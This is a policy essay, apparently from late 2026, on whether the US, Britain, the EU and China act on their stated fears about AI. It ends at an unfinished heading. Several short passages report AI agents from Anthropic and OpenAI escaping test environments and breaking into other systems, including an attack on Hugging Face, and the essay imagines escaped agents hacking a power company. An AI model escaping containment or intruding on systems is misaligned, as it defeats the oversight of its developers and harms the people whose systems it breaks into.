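*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden's October executive order, required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Three weeks after Trump revoked it, Vance said in Paris, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety", and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry". In June 2025 the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In its first year, the administration's conduct matched its statements quite closely.

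On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated as a break with his earlier policy. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The month of early access that Trump asked for applies only to these models, and developers can choose with officials which other partners get them early.

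The order is also narrow. The classified test measures only a model's ability to attack computer systems, and the text does not mention biological weapons or the loss of human control. One clause bars reading the section on testing as authority for compulsory licensing. Trump provided no new money. He told budget officials to look for spare funds in existing grant programmes, and made the whole order subject to what Congress had appropriated. Officials finished the voluntary framework for testing in early August, but the White House official who confirmed this would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Outsiders therefore could not tell what companies had agreed to.

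At least one foreign commentator thought the order went further than its wording. In *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("US issues new AI executive order"), a commentary on the Chinese military's news site, Wang (王, 2026) argued that Trump was keeping up an appearance of not interfering while giving the NSA a regular way to see new models early. Wang also thought the voluntary standard could become compulsory, since companies would come under pressure to show that they met it. The commentary is slanted and warns of a new "military-industrial complex" for AI, but its readers would have been better prepared for the next American move than people who relied on the order's clause against licensing.

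Ten days after the order, on the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to two recently released models. Mythos 5 is very good at finding flaws in software, and Fable 5 is a version of it with safeguards for wider use. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had no practical way to comply except to switch both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the directive unprecedented. The government had just ruled out compulsory permits under its new scheme, yet it used export law to take a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours.

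It is hard to say whether the June directive shows concern about catastrophe. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Some observers therefore saw the directive as further punishment. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, could not tell whether it was an attack on one company or an extreme form of concern for national security. He also pointed out that the same administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China.

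A government acting on a security concern, rather than punishing Anthropic, would probably treat equally capable models alike. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had shown it only a narrow way round the safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. If so, singling out Anthropic looks more like punishment, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. The way the ban ended fits a security concern better. After two weeks officials gave some trusted American firms access to Mythos, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). On 30 June they lifted the remaining limits after a Commerce Department review,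 as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A government that wanted to hurt the company could have kept the ban longer, particularly as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Trump boasted in his September "hoax" posts that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, ABC News reported. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a government has little reason to restrain a company over an imaginary danger. But his remark that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president fairly described what happened in June, when the executive acted against one company at its own discretion, without a standing rule.

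Over the following weeks, Trump began to speak very differently about the danger but hardly changed his view of binding rules. On 29 September he promised to "never stifle the growth" of the technology, and later that day he signed an accord with the heads of the main AI companies. The companies agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire outside auditors and set up board committees to read the auditors' findings, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies had already taken or promised some of these steps, so they could comply without changing much. The text left open the possibility of making the steps law "over time".

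In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The June order, the September accord and the November speech all point to voluntary arrangements. How Trump proposed to deal with the danger was a better predictor of American policy than whether he called it real in a given week.

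Federal agencies had also started to act before Trump's tone changed. In the summer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened a probe of Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas, which sought documents on incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). When Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, part of his government was already looking into them. The FTC can investigate without taking a view on extinction because it enforces consumer protection law, and only has to ask whether companies treated their customers unfairly or misled them.

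Some officials appear in more than one part of this record. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a member of the Super Intelligence Force, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes him as one of its two heads. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who had publicly attacked Anthropic, is also a member. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), and Trump wants it to consult religious groups and consumers as well as companies. Its members could use it to manage a serious danger, to discipline a disliked company or to calm voters before the midterm elections, and its first months would look much the same in each case.

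### Britain pays but does not legislate

Britain's government has talked about the danger more consistently than America's, but has legislated less than it promised. Labour's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation" for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its planned laws, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that they now preferred a broader bill, which would also cover copyright and take at least another year. They had published no bill by the end of 2025.

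Meanwhile the British government kept paying for its AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government started the work in 2023 with £100 million. Labour renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in early 2025 and gives it about £66 million a year, by the institute's own account. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, though the United States has a much larger economy and most of the leading AI companies.

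Ministers gave the British institute no legal power to demand a model, so it tests what companies choose to share, which has been a good deal. Anthropic let it look for ways round Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which the institute published in December 2026, describes how two OpenAI models broke into its best-defended simulated company network. The institute had run both models with their safeguards switched off, which outsiders can't normally do. But a company that expected an embarrassing result could decline, and the institute's work would then depend on how much the company minded the bad publicity from refusing.

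This record looks more like reluctance to make large sacrifices for safety than like pretence. Ministers who privately thought the danger imaginary could have let the institute shrink when the government changed hands, and few voters would have noticed. The government balked at the law, which might have annoyed Washington and driven investment elsewhere. Parliament was not the obstacle, since Labour had a majority of more than 150 seats. A sceptic can still answer that £66 million is a small sum for a government and buys Britain influence and prestige whether or not ministers are worried. The funding shows that ministers value the institute, but it does not show how much they would give up for safety, as passing the law would have.

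### The European Union has the law

In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, quoting an open letter by researchers and company heads. At the 2025 Paris summit she promoted a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment. That week the Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and in November 2025 it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring.

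The part of the EU's AI Act that covers the most powerful models stayed in place throughout. European lawmakers agreed on the Act in December 2023. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out how companies can comply and covers risks such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control.

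Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of the two companies, possibly before the end of the month.

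As of early December, the Commission has asked questions but fined nobody. Its legal case may also fail, as some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission also has few staff for this work. Its AI Office had about 125 people in 2025 for the entire Act, and only some of them worked on the safety of advanced models. If the investigations stall, a shortage of engineers or a badly drafted exemption would explain it at least as well as a loss of political will.

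The European and American records also differ in how long commitments last. Von der Leyen's tone softened between 2023 and 2025, but the duties on advanced models survived because changing them would have required the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. Biden's order could be revoked without legislators' agreement. When European leaders sounded the most worried, an outsider had good reason to check whether a law backed their speeches and how many people would have to agree to repeal it.

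### China and the two meanings of safety

Chinese leaders have been fairly consistent in their public statements about AI risk. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in a decision that set the Party's priorities for several years. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response. A framework that Chinese regulators backed in September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's dangers.

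Outsiders disagree about what Chinese leaders' statements on AI risk mean, partly because one Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both "safety" and "security". Some think the leaders have come to share the fears of some of their scientists, while others think they mainly want AI that does not threaten the Communist Party.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which began work in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit, gives some support to each. Its founders wrote of setting early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", plainer language than almost any Western government uses. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How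 Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They judged that these experts appear genuinely worried, and saw signs in one of Xi's speeches that the group might be influencing the leadership.

But Singer and colleagues thought that the government itself probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. They found that the association existed mostly to represent China abroad and showed few signs of taking on work at home. It is a network of existing institutions, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. AI Frontiers noted that it had no Chinese-language website in mid-2025. Many observers had expected the Party's 2024 decision to lead instead to a domestic body that would test advanced models.

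Some of the association's members do test models. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing extreme risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models that it ran using software from the British institute. Voluntary commitments have been less successful. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments similar to the ones from Seoul. When the association presented a slightly stronger version the following summer, DeepSeek, then the best-known Chinese developer, did not sign it.

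The binding rules give the strongest support to the political reading. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Much of the assessment checks whether a model will produce forbidden political content. Regulators do enforce such rules. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the internet regulator reported dealing with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps that could undress people in photographs or clone their voices. A general AI law was in the government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not in the 2025 plan.

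China therefore already has a compulsory check before a model reaches the public, which American and British ministers have avoided, and Chinese companies bear the cost. Officials could add tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons or deceives its operators. They have the legal power to do this, so their choice to put political content first reflects something about their priorities. A lack of expertise would be a more plausible excuse than a lack of power, since AI Frontiers described Chinese work on evaluating extreme risks as far less developed than American or British work.

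Both readings could be true. A party that fears losing control of society might also fear losing control of machines, and the scientists at Tsinghua need not share the censors' motives. A case in which Chinese authorities held back a leading Chinese model because of a catastrophic danger unrelated to politics would distinguish between the readings. Even strict enforcement of the content rules would not, because a government would enforce them under either reading.

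### Unwilling, unable or persuaded otherwise

Similar gaps between what governments say and what they do can have different causes, and the cause affects what an outsider should expect next. If Britain has no law because ministers fear American retaliation, a change of attitude in Washington could lead to one fairly soon. If the European Commission is slow because it lacks engineers, it can hire them. But if a government never meant its warnings, more money would not make it act on them.

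A government's claim that it is unable to act is the easiest kind to check, because it can be compared with equally difficult things the government has done. The June directive showed that American officials could stop the distribution of a model in an afternoon under existing law, so they can't claim to lack the power to act in an emergency. Only Congress, however, could give them a lasting system of compulsory testing.

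When officials change their minds, their speeches and policy tend to shift at around the same time, often after some event. The American shift in 2026 came in stages. Officials had seen from Mythos how well a model could find flaws in software, and in July OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Vance may have been sincere in Paris, and Trump may have been sincere in both September and November, but that would not have helped anyone who relied on the earlier remark. Trump also had a reason to shift that was unrelated to new evidence about AI, since ABC News described the technology as a growing political liability before the midterms.

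Insincerity is much harder to establish without tapes or minutes, and nobody outside government has them for these decisions. In the most suspicious episode, France, Germany and Italy signed the Bletchley declaration at the start of November 2023, and within three weeks they were pressing the rest of the EU to drop binding rules for the most general AI models from the AI Act and rely on codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising young AI company that stood to gain. The three countries' leaders may have signed a warning they did not believe, or they may have believed it and thought codes of conduct would be enough. It may also be that the officials who went to Bletchley had little say over those responsible for industry. The other member states and the European Parliament refused, and the Commission is now preparing to enforce duties that the three governments tried to remove.

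## The US–China talks on AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Laws and budgets show what a government will do about AI on its own, but not whether it would hold back if a rival did too. The best evidence on that comes from talks between the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries. Since November 2023 their leaders have repeatedly promised to discuss AI's dangers, and most of these promises had a date or a result that outsiders could check.

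Outsiders can also compare readouts, the summaries that each government publishes after a meeting. Both governments probably accept a point that appears in both readouts. When only one readout includes a point, the other government may have agreed to it but preferred not to publicise it, or the government that published it may have read too much into a polite remark.

| Meeting | Promise | What followed |
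|---|---|---|
| Near San Francisco, November 2023 | Government talks on AI | One meeting, in Geneva in May 2024 |
| Beijing, August 2024 | A second round of talks | None before Biden left office |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons | No known breach, and no way to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue on AI | A first session in September, during trade talks |
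| Washington, September 2026 | Another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting incidents | No confirmed exchange by early December, and no published rules for the channel |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans will take part in major military decisions, by the American account | China's readout leaves this out |

### One meeting in Geneva

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco two weeks after the Bletchley summit and agreed that their governments would talk about AI. The White House wrote that the talks should address the risks of advanced systems and improve safety. China's readout listed a government dialogue on AI among areas for cooperation and did not mention risk there.

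American and Chinese officials met for the dialogue in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, which compares the two governments' accounts of the meeting. The Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, such as limits on the chips it can buy. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no project. The outcomes were modest, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a report by Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory.

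Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that the delegations were badly matched. The United States sent technical experts under officials from the White House and the State Department. China's team came mainly from the foreign ministry department that handles North America and Oceania, with technology agencies in support. In Geopolitechs' view, Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with climate talks. China suspended those climate talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. If that view is right, Beijing may also stop AI talks over an unrelated dispute.

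The 2024 US election stopped the Geneva talks. The governments had agreed that August to hold a second round but hadn't done so when Trump took office. Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump's officials were lukewarm about reviving the talks and dealt with China mostly over chips. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue. Both governments had kept their 2023 promise to meet, so the gap is poor evidence that either made the promise insincerely, but it does show that a promise to meet commits governments to little afterwards.

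After Biden and Xi's last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that both had affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It required very little of the United States, which had already made the same commitment in its 2022 review of nuclear policy. Few leaders would want to let a machine make a launch decision in any case. The understanding resembles election pledges to keep things as they are, which parties nearly always fulfill. It also doesn't cover software that could influence a leader's decision, for example by wrongly reporting an incoming attack.

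### Two texts from one summit

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and on 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. China described their discussion as "constructive" (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). The White House had made no formal announcement by then, although Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both talked about the subject on television. When Fox News asked Trump about guardrails, he said it was "a little hard" to propose them because the two countries were competing, then said he wanted some. The Chinese announcement gave much more reason to expect results from the dialogue than Trump's interview did.

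The two governments kept their May promise and held talks about four months later. Beforehand, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report that Bessent would lead the American side. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters that a first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Asked about the talks on 7 September, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the two sides were in contact, according to Shao and Feng (2026), in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* ("Foreign ministry: China and the US are in contact on AI"). On 24 September China's commerce ministry confirmed that the dialogue had taken place during the eighth round of trade consultations, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

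By then Xi was in Washington on a state visit. Late on 25 September, the last day of the visit, the White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results, and China's State Council published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. The passages differ in only a few places, which suggests that negotiators had agreed on the wording.

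| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers to call AI of any kind "super intelligence." The two countries agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI in general, but the American title, taken literally, implies that they had begun negotiating over machines far more capable than people.

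The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's text, published a day later, used "AI" throughout. The name is a small matter, but this was a rare case in which outsiders could immediately check an American claim about what China had accepted, and China's text did not support it.

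The choice between "by" and "in" affects what would count as keeping the promise. The Chinese wording ("in") required the governments to hold an exchange between 1 and 30 November, while the American wording ("by") could also cover an exchange in October.

On 28 September, a reporter told China's foreign ministry that China had long argued for broad, multilateral governance of AI, but that the new arrangement looked like the narrow American approach, with its focus on safety and warnings. The reporter asked whether China was changing its position. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) ("China's foreign ministry on the China–US AI dialogue mechanism"). He didn't deny that the design was closer to American ideas. If the reporter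 was right, China had accepted a format it would not have chosen, which is mild evidence that it wanted the talks.

### The incident channel

Some American commentators have compared the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most kinds of nuclear test that August. But they kept building warheads for decades. Two governments can want to avoid an accidental war and still intend to outdo each other, so agreeing to a hotline is weak evidence that either would accept limits.

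Both governments have clear selfish reasons to want an AI channel. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". One Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter article *China US launch AI dialogue* worried that a country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. For example, if an American company's AI agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's systems, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the break-in.

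A channel can help with that only if the two sides know when to use it. Berkowitz noted in September that it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each government would tell the other. On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two sides had agreed to establish. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, before the channel existed. The terms published so far are vague enough that either government could argue that a similar attack required a warning or that it was a domestic matter.

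The fullest public description of how the channel might work came from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), which cites a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, reports that time was very short in September, so the two governments planned to discuss the details in November. They needed to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and to decide which incidents to report, how soon and with what information. The piece also called for consequences if a government failed to report.

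That last demand addresses a real weakness, since a government whose model has escaped will be tempted to keep quiet, and the other side can't distinguish that silence from a month without incidents. An insincere government would have less reason to ask for penalties that it might one day face itself. But the account represents China's position only unofficially, so Beijing could easily disown the idea, and none of the official Chinese texts quoted above includes the demand.

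Even a channel with clear rules may fail when relations are bad. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. For this reason, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine test messages would be a simple way to build that habit, and they would also show outsiders that the channel works.

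### Shenzhen and the November exchange

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. On 10 November, Bessent had said in New York that the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

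On 20 November, back from China, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He counted this among the trip's major achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at length, and his description changes as he goes on. He began with "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing its own target or a ship's defences firing at an incoming missile, but a rule about major operations would not.

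China's readout does not confirm any of these versions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposes that the two countries communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. He does not mention the armed forces. The agreed result in the readout is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The fuller Chinese-language version, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm goods, energy and "super intelligence". The Chinese text uses Trump's term only there, as a field for cooperation, with no reference to danger.

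The readout doesn't contradict Bessent either. Xi's general remark is consistent with a private agreement on military decisions, and China may have left such an agreement out because, for instance, its army had not approved the wording. But Bessent may also have made Xi's remark sound more specific than it was. Suppose an outsider who heard Bessent thought it 60% likely that the two leaders had agreed on the military point. Suppose also that China would have published such an agreement half the time. China's silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, and the outsider's estimate should fall to 43%. The September claim about Trump's terminology is a reason to start lower than 60%.

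Even a real agreement might change very little, because an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine-generated list of targets is still "involved" in the decision. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, wrote nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with great interest but had not gone into what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The headline's phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in China's readout, and BigGo Finance collects news from elsewhere, so the phrase is weak evidence of an agreement.

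It is still unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin described it in a picture caption as due that month. The caption accompanied a commentary by Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The US–China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), which argues that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December neither government appeared to have announced a date, a place or a delegation.

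Either government could say that the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange, since AI came up there and the date fits both texts. But the Chinese officials Xinhua lists at that meeting were senior political figures, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi and He Lifeng, the vice-premier who handles trade talks with Washington. They would not normally work out how many hours a government has to report an escaped model. If specialists met privately, as sometimes happens, the governments kept their promise, but outsiders can't yet know that. If no specialists met, the governments missed the first deadline they had set in writing, though a delay of a few weeks is common in diplomacy and would mean much less than a delay of two years.

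### Chips and export controls

Both governments also made decisions about AI trade during these months. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the American government. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips. Bessent said in his CNBC interview that it was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because the country was trying to build its own.

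On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. The administration could have waited a week if reassuring Xi had been its priority. Allegations about Nvidia's links to China had become a scandal that month, which may have influenced the timing. Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also voiced different views on chip restrictions, though Bessent played this down. Because the Treasury leads the talks with China and the Commerce Department controls the chips, a Chinese official would be unwise to treat the timing as a coordinated message.

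China went ahead with the meeting and published a warm readout. This is modest evidence that Xi values stable relations, because he could have protested or postponed without losing much, but it isn't evidence about his view of AI risk.

A month earlier, on 16 October, Beijing had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese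 AI* (2026).

The light treatment of open-source models fits poorly with that aim. Anyone can download an open model and remove its safeguards, so a government worried mainly about terrorists would probably start with open models. The draft looks much like what a government would write if it wanted to keep its best engineering from rivals while spreading Chinese models around the world. Bessent said in May that the two countries would work on a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and Brookings lists open-source models among the issues the dialogue has to settle. If China decided to hold back a dangerous open model, that would be stronger evidence of its intent than the list of 23 technologies.

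Export controls are generally weak evidence of willingness to cooperate. A government that feared an AI catastrophe might restrict chips to slow a reckless rival, but one that cared only about winning would restrict them too. Chip sales are just as ambiguous. The H200 decision suggests that Trump did not regard Chinese AI as an urgent danger, but it also brought in money and may have kept Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers. Observers still read chip diplomacy closely. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, joined Trump's flight to the May summit during a refuelling stop in Alaska, it looked like a sudden decision and set off speculation. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Nvidia sources later said that Huang's place on the flight had been arranged two days earlier.

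### Talking from ahead

In his May interview with CNBC, Bessent called America the undisputed leader in AI. He said the talks with China on guardrails would happen "because the Chinese are substantially behind us", though he added that China had a very advanced AI industry. His answer was unscripted, and he may only have been reassuring American viewers that talking was not a sign of weakness. But if he meant it, American willingness to talk depends on a lead that could shrink.

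The position makes some sense. Suppose the United States is twelve months ahead and both countries promise to spend three months on extra safety tests. If China cheats, the American lead falls to nine months. If the lead were only two months, the same cheating would leave the United States a month behind. A country that is far ahead can therefore risk trusting a rival it knows little about, but it would become more cautious as the gap closed.

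However, Trump's remarks suggest that the American lead makes his government willing to talk but not to accept limits. In May he thought competition made guardrails hard to agree on, and in September, according to The Straits Times, he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said in November that keeping the lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. If the United States avoids limits while it is ahead in order to stay ahead, and would avoid talks if it fell behind, it would not agree to much at any stage of the race. Bessent did make an exception for human control of major military operations, which he said had nothing to do with competition, though that is also the promise that would constrain either side least.

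China, which is behind in AI, could gain from a joint slowdown that held back American companies, or lose from one that kept it permanently behind. The Soviet Union faced a similar choice in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and proposed to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviets refused and tested their own bomb three years later. The superpowers first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, once their forces were roughly equal. If AI follows that pattern, a narrower American lead could make an agreement more likely, contrary to what Bessent's remark implies. The comparison is loose, because missiles were easy to count by satellite and neither side expected to win outright by building a few more.

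Outsiders could judge whether Bessent meant his condition by how American officials act after China releases a strong AI model. Cancelling or postponing talks would show that he did, while pressing for more detailed rules would mean he probably said it only for the television audience.

### What the readings predict for Miami and after

The most hopeful reading is that the talks are a modest but worthwhile start. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. Xiao thinks practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and an expert quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue* calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow work such as comparing safety tests and running parallel exercises. If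 these people are right, details should now start to appear. The next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year. At the summit or soon afterwards, the two governments should name the people who run the channel, publish a definition of a reportable incident and set a date for specialists to meet. A successful test of the channel should follow by the spring.

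A second reading is that each government is using the talks for political advantage. Trump can show voters that he is managing the danger while he promises to win the race. Xi can appear as a responsible leader and an equal, and can keep telling other countries that the United Nations should be in charge. This would explain why the two governments agree so readily on human control, which nobody opposes, and why each kept its own name for the technology. On this reading, they would issue another pair of friendly readouts from Miami with little new in them. In the following months, each government would announce its own rules and blame the other for the lack of joint ones. When the first serious incident happened in one country, the other's government would learn of it from the press.

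The third reading is that trade drives the diplomacy. The Treasury leads the AI talks on the American side, and the only confirmed working session took place during trade consultations. Every agreement on AI in 2026 came from a summit that also dealt with tariffs or farm goods. Trump and Xi still have to complete tariff cuts and decide the future of a tariff truce that, according to BigGo Finance, expires in January. If this reading is right, a trade deal in Miami would probably bring a new date for the AI dialogue, and a breakdown in the trade talks would suspend it, even if the risks from AI had grown in the meantime.

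The record so far fits the trade reading best, mainly because of who runs the talks and when they happen. But it covers only a few months, and the readings overlap. Two governments could begin talking about AI for the sake of a trade deal and then find the talks useful. A good summit in Miami would not help outsiders choose between the three readings, since all of them allow for a friendly announcement. A quarrel over tariffs, chips or Taiwan would be a better test. If the channel stayed open and specialists from both countries kept meeting during the quarrel, the trade reading would be harder to defend, and outsiders would have their first evidence that both governments value the talks for what they might prevent.

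## How much evidence is enough to rely on a stated position

If American and Chinese specialists kept meeting during a tariff dispute, an outsider would have more reason to trust both governments' promises on AI. Whether that would be enough to act on depends partly on how much the outsider would lose by being wrong.

### The belief threshold

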